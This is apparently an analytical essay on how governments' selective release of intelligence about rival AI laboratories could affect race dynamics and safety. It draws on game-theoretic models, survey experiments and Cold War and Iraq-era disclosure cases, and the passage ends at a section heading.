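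The rival cannot respond the same way to every warning. If it always sped up, advanced laboratories, which have the most to lose from pursuit, would mostly keep quiet. Most warnings would then come from less advanced laboratories, and pursuit would not be worthwhile. If the rival never sped up, advanced laboratories would report as readily as others, and pursuit would be worthwhile. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after some warnings, at a rate that keeps its belief that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory at exactly 60 per cent.

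A reporting subsidy encourages more laboratories to publish and, for a given rate of pursuit, draws in advanced ones disproportionately. The rival's belief would rise above 60 per cent if it did not accelerate more often, which deters some of the advanced laboratories again. Warnings and acceleration therefore both increase, while the warnings reveal no more about progress than before. Ding's example gives these results, starting from an accident risk of 3.6 per cent without warnings:

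| Subsidy | Projects that publish a warning | Warnings that trigger acceleration | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 11% | −0.02 |
| 1.725 | 2.6% | 38% | −0.04 |
| 3.25 | 4.2% | 61% | −0.02 |
| 6.25 | 7.7% | 100% | +0.08 |

Without a subsidy, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model. The laboratory gains only a lower chance of an accident that would also hurt it, and it must pay for the report and face pursuit by its rival. It therefore publishes only if the protection outweighs the extra danger from a faster rival. The reduction in risk is less certain if the laboratory receives publicity or a subsidy for publishing, or if the warning protects its own customers while the resulting race endangers other people.

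Ding also considers adding a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders. With the subsidy of 3.25, acceleration after a public warning falls from 61 to 8 per cent, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

Real cases are harder to interpret. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI soon expanded its own security programme. Ding notes that we can't tell from the public record whether the warning affected the expansion. There is clearer evidence that laboratories react to news of progress. OpenAI reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that others had made a breakthrough.

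### When a government reveals its rival's progress

In Ding's model, the sender reports its own findings, as firms do in most models of disclosure. These firms may publish to show commitment or to persuade competitors to give up. None of these models directly describes a government that publishes intelligence on a foreign laboratory, since it is reporting on a rival's progress rather than its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues take what each state knows as given and leave disclosure and spying to later research.

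The foreign laboratory can no longer keep quiet. The nearest case in Ding is compulsory publication, under which every dangerous finding becomes public. Readers then have no reason to suspect that advanced laboratories are withholding theirs, so the rival's belief rises to 70 per cent and the rival always accelerates. With the numbers in Ding's example, accident risk rises by 0.2 percentage points, or by 0.8 points if officials sanitise the warning so heavily that defenders cannot use it.

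The government also doesn't suffer the competitive loss that restrains Ding's laboratory. If American laboratories speed up after a release about China, the Chinese laboratory suffers that loss, while the US government may welcome the acceleration or gain support for its budget. This political benefit works like a large reporting subsidy, so the government's decision to publish is not evidence that the release makes anyone safer.

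Declassification gives most of the new information to the American side. A Chinese laboratory already knows how good its unreleased model is and can test released American ones. It learns from the declassification that the Americans also know how good its model is. It may then expect them to hurry, and cut its own precautions in response. A confidential briefing for American laboratories might avoid that response, but those laboratories could still hurry because of the news.

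A laboratory usually knows its own progress, but a government has to estimate a rival's and can choose which evidence to release. In Armstrong's model with e = 1, suppose the leader is ahead by 0.8 but a selective release convinces it that the gap is 0.2. It cuts its safety level from 0.8 to 0.2. It still wins the race, but the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 80 per cent even though the rival has made no progress. If the release instead makes a gap of 0.2 look like 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and a rival that knows the true gap can win with a safety level just under 0.6. The chance of disaster would then be about 40 per cent, half what it would be if both sides knew the truth. A government that fears defeat more than an accident therefore has a reason to make its rival look closer than it is.

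## What experiments show about publics and competitors

The theory of selective release depends on how readers treat a published secret, and the race models depend on how competitors react to one another. Researchers have tested parts of both on members of the public, with little or no money at stake.

### The pull of the word "secret"

Travers, Van Boven and Judd proposed in *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014) that people use secrecy as a shortcut for judging quality. In the first of their three experiments about US foreign policy, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

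The second experiment used two real government papers from 1995 on whether the United States should try to stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department's paper supported intervention and the National Security Council's opposed it (Roggeveen 2013, *Want your report to be read and believed?*). Some participants learned that the State Department's paper had been classified, others that the National Security Council's had. On a scale from 1 to 11, they rated the quality of secret information at 7.46 on average and public information at 6.93 (Richey 2013, *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*), a difference that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

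The third experiment used a 1978 National Security Council memo about selling jets to Taiwan. As the researchers explain in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, some participants believed that the memo had been secret until recently, and others that it had always been public. Those who thought it had been secret found it more accurate and useful, and considered the council's decisions wiser. Richey gives a correlation of 0.41 between the two ratings, with a p-value of 0.003. These figures imply only about 50 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

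Half a point on an eleven-point scale will seldom change anyone's mind. In a selective release, however, it would add to the error that the omissions cause, because readers would give extra weight to the reports the government chose to publish. Readers could also underrate open evidence because it was never secret, even though a repeatable test of a downloadable Chinese model may be better evidence than an agent's report about an unreleased one.

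It is debatable whether people are wrong to trust secret reports more than open ones. Dick Heuer, commenting on Richey's summary, asked for evidence that they are. Kristan Wheaton replied that participants rated the same text differently depending on its label. Both points can be valid. Trusting secrets may be a sensible rule if agencies classify what is hard to find out, but it is a poor one when an agency chooses which secrets to publish in order to win an argument.

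The participants had no reason to suspect that officials were trying to persuade them, because the documents had come out under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. Readers who know that a government is trying to persuade them may discount what it publishes. Officials, who see classified papers every day, may also react differently from the public, but the experiments can't show in which direction.

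### Accusations from a distrusted government

Labeling information as secret is unlikely to help much if the audience distrusts the government that publishes it. For *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, Chaudoin and Lim (2025) surveyed 6,742 people in October 2024: 1,664 in Turkey, 1,704 in India, 1,672 in Indonesia and 1,702 in South Africa. They chose these countries because none is firmly aligned with the West or with its rivals.

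All respondents read that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. One randomly chosen group also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and another read the same sentence with the International Criminal Court (ICC) as the accuser. Respondents then rated, out of 100, how likely it was that Russian leaders had committed war crimes. The average rating was 68.7 among those who read no accusation. The table shows how many points each accusation added or removed, with respondents divided at their country's median for trust in the accuser and for prior belief in Russia's guilt.

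| Respondents | US accusation | ICC accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust in the accuser, already thought Russia guilty | −4.4 | −3.0 |
| Low trust, doubted Russia's guilt | −3.2 | −0.8 |
| High trust, already thought Russia guilty | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| High trust, doubted Russia's guilt | −0.3 | +2.8 |
| Everyone | −2.1 | −0.3 |

The American accusation backfired, with statistically significant effects overall and in both low-trust groups. None of the ICC figures is significant at the 5 per cent level, although the −3.0 and the +2.8 differ significantly from each other.

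Chaudoin and Lim explain the backlash with Bayes' rule, which implies that even a true accusation can lower belief in guilt if the government making it has a bad enough reputation. Someone who puts the chance of Russian guilt at 70 per cent and thinks the accuser is right 80 per cent of the time should raise that estimate to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or 90 per cent, after an accusation. If the same person thinks the accuser is right only 40 per cent of the time, the accusation counts as evidence of innocence, and the estimate should fall to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18), or 61 per cent.

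A public accusation may also further damage the accuser's reputation. Trust in the United States fell by about 1.5 points out of 100 among people who read its accusation against Russia, while trust in the ICC rose by about 1.8 points when it made the same accusation. Bayes' rule doesn't fully explain this, because people who already thought Russia was guilty should have trusted either accuser more for agreeing with them. Chaudoin and Lim suggest, but did not test, that respondents believe a court weighs evidence before making an accusation.

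The effects on support for policies were weaker. Chaudoin and Lim write in their introduction that the American accusation reduced support for measures such as sanctions, but their regressions show a change of about 0.02 points on a five-point scale, well within sampling error. Inattention may have reduced all the measured effects, because only 57 per cent of respondents could later pick the right accuser from three options.

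Chaudoin and Lim advise governments to speak through international organisations, much as Carnegie and Carson do for nuclear intelligence. Their data support this mainly as a way to avoid harm, because belief in Russian guilt was 1.8 points higher when the ICC made the accusation than when the United States did, but no higher than when there was no accuser.

How far the experiment applies to Chinese AI depends on what Washington publishes. Like Carnegie and Carson's theory, it fits an accusation of illicit distillation better than news that a Chinese model is good. If the distilled models were American, the United States would be both the accuser and the injured party. Chaudoin and Lim cite Cohen and Powers (2024), who found that accusations from the wronged country had weak effects because people considered them less credible. Beijing's replies may also fail to persuade. Chaudoin and Lim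 cite another experiment, by Mattingly and Sundquist (2023), in which positive Chinese messages persuaded Indian respondents but attacks on the United States backfired.

The experiment can't show whether readers see through a selective release. Respondents read an accusation with no intelligence behind it and had no way of knowing what else they might have read. Chaudoin and Lim deliberately leave out of their model the inferences from silence that the unravelling result depends on.

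### Rebuttals and leaks

Governments also publish intelligence to counter an opponent's story. *The causes and consequences of public misperceptions* (Justwan, Baumgaertner and Berejikian, 2026) reports two survey experiments, one run on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, and the other in February 2024. Both experiments randomly varied whether people read false Russian justifications for the war and whether they read fact-checks by American leaders. Some of the false claims reduced support for sanctions on Russia and for military aid to Ukraine, and highly emotive claims were especially likely to change opinions. This finding is about the effect of the false claims, so it is not evidence that official rebuttals work. A warning that a hostile state is about to overtake one's own in AI is also emotive, but neither survey asked about AI.

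Readers of an authorised leak don't know who is speaking. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues that such leaks can raise support for military action because people infer from them that the policy will succeed, and examines the idea in two survey experiments. If that is right, anonymity may reduce a government's credibility less than one would expect. However, supporting the use of force differs from believing a technical claim, and a leak that a rival's model is ahead involves no policy whose success readers could infer.

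An American survey in June 2023 showed 1,511 adults the first page of an invented intelligence assessment, supposedly leaked, on Russian chemical weapons in Syria. Some saw a picture of the page and others read the same words as plain text, and all rated how likely it was that Russia had supplied the weapons. A follow-up with 1,206 adults replaced Russia with North Korea and asked whether the document seemed authentic. The picture and the plain text contained the same two key judgments, each with "high confidence" and no dissent, so the comparison isolates the effect of the document's appearance. To learn whether readers notice a confidence level or the omission of a dissent, researchers would have to vary those instead.

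### A race played for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests competitors instead of audiences. People recruited online played in pairs as rival companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won a prize worth £2, far more than the payments for individual rounds.

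A winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment, for winners who chose it every round. The results below cover the 338 participants in the main analysis, from the second round onwards.

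| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Players were no more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, although the researchers had predicted they would be. They took somewhat fewer risks at either level than at 10 per cent, a condition the researchers added after the first results came in. A player's taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, did not predict Unsafe choices.

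The rival's behaviour mattered more. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had just done so. The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less solid. A player falls one step behind when the rival chooses Unsafe twice while the player chooses Safe. When both had just chosen Safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. But this result is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. Among players whose own last choice was Unsafe, the estimated effect of trailing is slightly negative.

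The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. People may copy a rival's risk-taking, and some may also take risks to catch up. Taking risks to catch up fits the formal models in which a laggard cuts precautions if it can still win.

If laboratories behave the same way, what a government reveals about a rival's safety practices may matter more than what it reveals about the rival's scores. News that a Chinese laboratory had skipped its safety tests could encourage American laboratories to skip theirs, even if the Chinese model had not improved. But the players were members of the public with a mean age of 28, competing for a couple of pounds, and a setback hurt only the winner. An AI accident could also hurt the losing laboratory and everyone else. That might make competitors more careful,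 or it might only mean that others suffer some of the harm.

Both players in this race always saw each other's last choice, progress and accumulated risk, which is more than any laboratory knows about a foreign competitor. To test the effect of publishing intelligence, researchers would have to show some players the rival's position and hide it from others. A test of selective release would also need a third group, shown only the moves that someone who would benefit from their hurrying had chosen to reveal.

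## Cold War releases about the Soviet Union

When a government opens its files, historians can compare what it told the public with what it knew at the time. Four American releases about the Soviet Union allow that comparison. The US government said in 1949 that the Soviets had the atomic bomb, in 1961 that they were behind the United States in missiles, from 1981 that they were arming on a vast scale, and in 1983 that they had knowingly destroyed an airliner.

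### The Soviet bomb, 1949

On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up traces of radioactivity on its filters. The detection system's 111 earlier alarms had all come from earthquakes and other natural events. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified records for the National Security Archive, describes how more flights, collected rainwater and British aircraft north of Scotland confirmed the detection. By 19 September, scientists had concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb in late August. The CIA had given mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb, with mid-1950 as a possibility, and one of its offices repeated that estimate on 20 September.

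Officials disagreed about whether to tell the public about the Soviet test. Savage (1949), a State Department official who drafted answers for the press, recorded that the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, and the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, advised against announcing it for the time being. A White House aide told Savage that the American people had had about all the bad news they could stand. President Truman announced it because he thought the United States would look hopelessly unaware if the Soviet government did so first, according to *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of a history by Michael Gordin. Gordin argues that Soviet leaders never meant to announce the test.

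The very short *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (Truman, 1949), issued on 23 September, gave one new fact: "within recent weeks an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R." Truman added that other countries' development of atomic energy "was to be expected" and called for international control of it.

Truman withheld the date, the place, the type of device and the method of detection, and he avoided the word "bomb". His defence secretary, Louis Johnson, refused to tell reporters when or where the explosion had happened (Papers Past's *Russians Have Bomb*), and newspapers guessed that American earthquake instruments had detected it. The secrecy hid the method from the public better than from Moscow, which learned it from spies at the British embassy, as Burr recounts.

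Truman also did not mention that the intelligence agencies had been wrong about the timing and had expected the Soviet bomb years later. His assurance that the government had "always" taken the probability of a foreign bomb into account was true only in the sense that it expected one eventually. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his journal that it was "bunk" to say the government had expected the test. In October the director of the CIA told a congressional committee in closed session that his agency had been wrong by only a few months. The committee's chairman then read out the estimate, which had predicted a Soviet bomb in mid-1953.

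The Soviet news agency, Tass, replied within days that foreigners might have noticed blasting for canals and mines, and claimed that the Soviet Union had had the atomic weapon since 1947. American officials answered that their instruments would have detected an earlier test (New Zealand Press Association's *Grave Doubts Held*). To dispute the Soviet claim, they had to hint at the detection system that Truman had declined to describe.

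According to Burr, Soviet leaders had wanted secrecy because they feared that news of a test would speed up American weapons work. That work did speed up. Lilienthal (1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*) told Truman that the commission had been reviewing its entire programme since the discovery. The review covered a "Super", or hydrogen bomb, with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Three of the five commissioners opposed developing it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have such a weapon if the United States did not. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Truman asked at the last meeting, "Can the Russians do it?", and decided to go ahead after his advisers nodded.

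The test probably mattered much more to the hydrogen bomb decision than the announcement did, because the officials involved would have known about the test anyway and argued almost entirely in secret. Publicity had a smaller effect on the timing of the decision. By mid-January 1950 journalists had begun to write about the dispute, and Truman pressed for a quick decision before public discussion could force his hand. Claims of larger effects are harder to test. The American stockpile grew from about 170 atomic bombs in 1949 to about 830 in 1952, but the Korean War began in between. Schweber and Wellerstein think that even Gordin overstates the importance of this one test.

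Secrecy about detection may also have made a test ban less likely. Two of the commission's scientific advisers, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed that countries pledge not to build hydrogen bombs, since existing instruments would probably reveal any test. According to the essay in The New York Review of Books, this was a missed chance for a test ban, and nobody put the idea to the president. Outsiders could hardly have argued for such a ban, because they did not know how well the United States could detect a test.

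### The missile gap, 1958–1961

Kennedy (1958) warned in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958* of a "missile-lag period" in which the Soviet Union would be far ahead of the United States. He expected the greatest danger between 1960 and 1964. The "missile gap" became one of his themes in the 1960 presidential campaign.

The secret estimates at first supported the fear of a missile gap, then undermined it. A National Intelligence Estimate of February 1960 projected 140 to 200 Soviet intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In June 1961 the intelligence agencies put the number of launchers at 50 to 100, with sharp dissents in both directions. By September, with many more satellite photographs, they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, still above the true number of about four.

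In January 1961, shortly before he left office, President Eisenhower told Congress that the missile gap showed every sign of being a fiction. He did not publish the photographs that supported him, so the public had only his word against the incoming president's.

The new administration made its first disclosure by accident in February 1961, when the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters at an informal briefing that he had found no missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour. This embarrassed the White House, and Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reported that Republicans called the gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign". Many years later, McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that the two men had concluded by February or March that the gap was in America's favour. His account may oversimplify events, since Murrow (1961), the head of the US Information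 Agency, was still describing the gap that spring as real but "of limited significance", and the estimate of 50 to 100 launchers came even later.

Gilpatric made the deliberate disclosure in a speech to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, on 21 October 1961. Kennedy and the State Department had approved the speech (Time's *Our Real Strength*). Gilpatric said that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe the Kremlin's boasts, and that a Soviet attack would be "an act of self-destruction" (Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman Anyone Who Attacks U.S. Will Be Destroyed*). He listed hundreds of American bombers, 96 missiles on submarines and dozens of intercontinental missiles. He said the United States could strike back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike.

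He gave no figure for Soviet missiles and did not mention satellites, so the American public heard the conclusion without the evidence. Soviet leaders already knew how many missiles they had, and they learned that Washington knew too. In Riemer and Sobelman's terms, this was coercive disclosure.

In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Gilpatric recalled that the speech was meant to influence Soviet conduct over access to Berlin and to steady the NATO allies. It is hard to credit the speech with much success in Berlin, because Khrushchev had dropped his deadline for a settlement there four days before Gilpatric spoke, and American and Soviet tanks faced each other in the city a week afterwards.

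The speech may also have pushed Khrushchev towards putting missiles in Cuba, but this is disputed. The historian Michael Beschloss argues that it publicly humiliated Khrushchev and gave him a reason to look for a quick remedy. The Soviet Union had plenty of medium-range missiles, which could reach the United States only from somewhere close by, such as Cuba. Khrushchev's memoirs partly support this view. He wrote that the missiles would even up the balance of power, but he put the defence of Cuba against an American invasion first. He also resented the American missiles in Turkey, and he did not decide on the Cuban deployment until about seven months after the speech.

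Khrushchev had known of his weakness all along, so the speech could have contributed to his decision to put missiles in Cuba only by making it public that the Americans knew too. For several years he had gained influence from missiles he did not have. After the speech, he could get the same influence only from real missiles within range. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Gilpatric said he did not regard the Cuban deployment as "a major strategic move", but as an important tactical step that would complicate American dealings with NATO and over Berlin. The speech may well have been one of several causes, but nobody has produced a document in which Khrushchev gives it as his reason.

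In March 1961, Kennedy had asked Congress for more missiles and submarines, a build-up that the false missile gap had helped to justify. The build-up continued after the disclosure in October.

### "Soviet Military Power", 1981–1991

Twenty years later, the Pentagon argued the opposite, that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. Classified files held far more than it could publish. For instance, the CIA's *The Development of Soviet Military Power* assessed trends since 1965 and prospects for the 1980s. The agency finished this internal report in April 1981 and did not release it until 2012.

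The Defense Department published *Soviet Military Power* that September, after months of work to declassify the material. The text condensed briefings for NATO's defence ministers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Military Power* (1981). The glossy 99-page booklet had colour charts, drawings and photographs. Officials told a reporter, whose article is in the CIA's files, that they wanted to dispel doubts in the United States and Western Europe about the Soviet build-up. The Pentagon planned only one edition and did not date it, but continued the series for a decade (DIA's *Exposing the Truth*). Bills now before Congress would use the same annual format for reports on foreign AI.

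The booklet described Soviet nuclear and conventional forces as "substantially more capable" than in the early 1970s and Soviet ground forces in Europe as superior. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon's new book of Soviet military might* noted that the booklet would make the decisions the administration was about to announce on a new bomber and the MX missile seem more acceptable.

The first edition said little about the American and allied forces that faced the Soviet ones. It gave the number of Soviet tanks, for example, but did not explain how NATO planned to destroy them. The Soviet defense ministry exploited this omission in 1982 with its own glossy booklet, *Whence the Threat to Peace*, which described American weapons at length and said little about Soviet ones. The US defense secretary's annual report for fiscal year 1984 had a similar problem. *The Failure to Defend Defense*,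 an article in the CIA's files, complained that the report omitted facts about the military balance. Earlier reports had included many of the qualifications needed to interpret such numbers.

Checks on the series came piecemeal, and the results were mixed:

| Claim in the series | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| The Soviet military build-up was relentless | In 1983 the CIA told Congress that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since 1976 |
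| Lasers at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan could threaten satellites | American visitors in 1989 found lasers far too weak for that |
| A large radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty on missile defences | The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation in 1989 |

The claim about the radar held up because its size, position and direction were visible from space, whereas analysts had to guess the power of a laser inside a building. The National Interest's *How the Pentagon Exaggerated Russia's Cold War Super Weapons* argues that the series was mostly propaganda that put known facts in the most aggressive light and treated unknowns as if the worst were likely.

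The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produced the series, credits it with exposing weapons that Moscow denied. The DIA's example is the SA-8 anti-aircraft missile, which it says the first edition detailed. The example is weak because the missile had already appeared in a Red Square parade in 1975.

The booklets' influence is also uncertain. Congress paid for a large military build-up in the early 1980s, but Reagan had promised one and won election before the first edition appeared. American public support for higher military spending fell steeply between 1980 and 1982, so the booklets evidently did not sustain it.

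### The flight 007 recordings, 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, flight 007, which had strayed over Soviet territory on its way to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. American and Japanese listening posts had recorded the Soviet pilots talking to the ground. At half past midnight in Washington, a senior State Department official telephoned the Soviet embassy and cited American tracking stations' findings about the flight, according to the Wilson Center's *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)* (1992), a top-secret Russian compilation.

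American officials also had evidence that the Soviets had made a mistake. An American RC-135 reconnaissance plane had been in the area when Soviet radar first detected the airliner. Seymour Hersh, a journalist who interviewed intelligence officers for a 1986 book, reported that Air Force analysts quickly concluded that Soviet controllers had confused the two aircraft.

The public account left little room for the possibility that the airliner had been shot down by mistake. The State Department published President Reagan's televised address of 5 September as *Korean Airline Massacre*. The next day Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador to the United Nations, played the intercepted recordings to the Security Council, where the United States had shown its photographs of missiles in Cuba in 1962. In ADST's *The Downing of KAL Flight 007* (2014), diplomats who served at the time recall that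 officials in Washington were much harsher than those at the embassy in Seoul.

The voices on the tape were genuine, but the Council heard only the pilots' side of the conversation. In a speech preserved by the Catt Center at Iowa State University, Kirkpatrick acknowledged that the pilots were answering ground controllers whose instructions were "not audible". The White House had disclosed the RC-135 two days earlier, in a statement that the State Department (1983) reprinted. *KAL 007*, from Lobster, a British magazine hostile to the intelligence agencies, says the White House did so only after a congressional leader had let the fact slip.

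The first American transcript also lacked an important line in which the Soviet pilot told his controller, about five and a half minutes before he launched his missiles, that he was firing bursts from his cannon. American officials had said they had no evidence of warning shots. The State Department published a corrected transcript on 11 September and explained that linguists had recovered the words by going over a poor recording again.

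Alvin Snyder, who produced the video for the Security Council, came to doubt that explanation. In 1996 he wrote that the government had deliberately distorted the information behind it, according to Green Left's *US hid evidence on shooting down of Korean airliner*. He recalled that the tape should have run for 50 minutes, but he received less than nine. This is one participant's account, and it does not establish who cut the tape or why. Investigators' later findings agree with his main point, that the film omitted evidence favourable to the Soviet side.

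The controllers' words became public after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin released the secret Soviet reports in October 1992 and then handed over the airliner's flight recorders. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN body, published its final report in June 1993 (Oberg). The report found that Soviet commanders had assumed the airliner was an RC-135. It also found that a controller had told the pilot to flash his lights and fire his cannon, but that the commanders had not tried hard enough to identify the plane, even though some of them had doubts.

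The pilot's testimony undermined both governments' versions. He told the newspaper *Izvestiya* in 1991 that the airliner had its lights on, that he never warned it by radio, and that he fired no tracer, the kind of shell whose path is visible at night. Oberg reports that the pilot's superiors had ordered him to lie about all three. Without tracer, the airliner's crew may never have noticed the cannon bursts. The main American charge was right and the Soviet denials were false, but the omitted material changed the offence from the knowing murder of civilians to a reckless failure to identify a target.

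The release still achieved much of its purpose. The Soviet government admitted responsibility on the day Kirkpatrick played the tape, after nearly a week of evasion. On 12 September it had to veto a resolution that deplored the shooting. The corrected transcript came out on 11 September, too late to change many first impressions.

### From missiles to AI models

Belief in the missile gap ended because launchers are easy to count. They take many months to build, stay in one place and look much the same to any analyst with a good photograph. The NIE of September 1961 could also predict that the Soviet force would grow little over the next few months, so Gilpatric's speech was still accurate when people read about it.

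Analysts can count large data centres from above, as they could count Soviet launchers, but they cannot infer a model's ability from the count. Two laboratories with the same number of chips can get very different results, and one of them can improve quickly by finding a better training method, without any new construction. Unlike a nuclear test, a completed training run does not send debris across the Pacific for analysts to detect. Estimates of an unreleased Chinese model are therefore more like the Pentagon's guesses about the lasers at Sary Shagan, where analysts could see the building but not what the equipment inside could do.

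Rivals also have different reasons to hide or exaggerate their capabilities. Stalin kept the Soviet atomic bomb secret, while Khrushchev claimed to have missiles that he did not have. A Chinese company that sells or gives away its models wants their abilities known, and any user can test its claims. Governments can therefore reveal less about such models than Truman could about the Soviet bomb.

The omissions in Cold War releases are more directly relevant to AI than the methods of counting. A report on Chinese models that left out American ones would repeat the fault of the first edition of *Soviet Military Power*, which left out American forces. Quotations from intercepted messages between Chinese engineers could mislead, as the flight 007 tape did, if officials left out the replies.

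Outsiders took about three years to learn that the missile gap was false, six to eight to learn the truth about the lasers and nearly ten to read what the Soviet controllers had said. Those corrections still mattered somewhat, because the weapons and governments the releases described lasted for years. If a misleading release about AI were corrected even a year later, the correction would concern models nobody was using any more, but the budgets and rules the release had helped to pass would still be in force.

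## Published summaries of estimates: Iraq in 2002 and Iran in 2007

Readers could check two later American releases much sooner. In October 2002 the CIA published a summary of the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq's weapons, which misled readers because officials had taken out many of the doubts. Nine months later the White House released enough of the secret text for anyone to compare the two. In December 2007 the agencies published their key judgments on Iran's nuclear programme almost word for word, with the doubts included, but most people heard only the opening clause.

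### What the Iraq summary left out

Work on the Iraq summary began before anyone had asked for the estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which investigated both documents, reported in 2004 that a White House committee had requested a white paper, an official account for the public, in May 2002. A CIA analyst worked on it on and off over the summer. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados cites a July draft as a sign that the campaign for war came before the findings. The draft alone is weak evidence, because the agencies had been assessing Iraq's weapons for years and already had judgments to summarise.

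In September 2002, senators who would soon vote on war with Iraq asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, and one of them, Richard Durbin, also asked for an unclassified summary. Analysts usually need months for an estimate but had about three weeks. Meanwhile, officials decided that the white paper's summary was too weak and replaced it with a declassified version of the estimate's key judgments. Analysts finished the estimate on 1 October, and officials published the white paper on 4 October, about a week before Congress voted.

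The table compares the secret wording in the CIA's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) with the wording in the CIA's white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002).

| Subject | Secret key judgments | White paper's key judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Limits of the evidence | "We lack specific information on many key aspects" | Nothing equivalent |
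| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
| Chemical stocks | "Although we have little specific information", probably 100 to 500 tons | "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
| Biological agents | "We judge Iraq has some" | "Iraq has some", with possible use "against the US Homeland" |
| Nuclear programme | "Most agencies" think Iraq is rebuilding it; the State Department's dissent follows | "Most analysts" think so; no State Department dissent |
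| Drones | "Probably intended to deliver biological warfare agent"; the Air Force disagrees | "Most analysts believe" this; no mention of the Air Force |

The white paper dropped "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings in all, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004). Its longer discussion restored little of the doubt. That discussion gave the full range of 100 to 500 tons and acknowledged that specific information was missing, but attributed the gap to Iraqi concealment. One sentence even began, "Limited insight into activities since 1998 clearly show".

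The white paper also played down dissent. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and analysts disagreed over whether it wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, or for artillery rockets. The white paper said that "most intelligence specialists" thought centrifuges and that "some" thought conventional weapons. It didn't disclose that the doubters were the Department of Energy, which employed the government's nuclear experts, and the State Department's intelligence bureau. The four agencies that had weighed evidence of every kind were split two against two, and officials got a majority only by counting two more agencies that specialise in collecting intercepts and satellite pictures. The white paper also omitted an objection from the Air Force, which knew more about drones than any other agency and thought that Iraq's new drone was probably for reconnaissance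 because it was so small.

The estimate also listed analysts' confidence levels. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces the list and underlines every passage missing from the white paper. Analysts had low confidence in their ability to assess when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons, whether he would secretly attack the United States, and whether in desperation he would share the weapons with al-Qaeda. They thought he was holding back from terrorist attacks for the time being, but would probably attempt them "if Baghdad feared an attack that threatened the survival of the regime". This suggested that an invasion could provoke the attack that supporters of the war hoped to prevent.

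The white paper omitted that judgment and raised the possibility of a biological attack on "the US Homeland" without the condition. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, a committee aide said that neither CIA director George Tenet nor the official who had overseen the estimate could say who added the words.

Some of the changes made Iraq look less dangerous. The white paper dropped the judgments that there was an even chance Iraq's programme included smallpox and that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered agents. Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the committee's vice-chairman, however, told reporters that the changes "broke all in one direction".

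### The officials' defence and the Senate's findings

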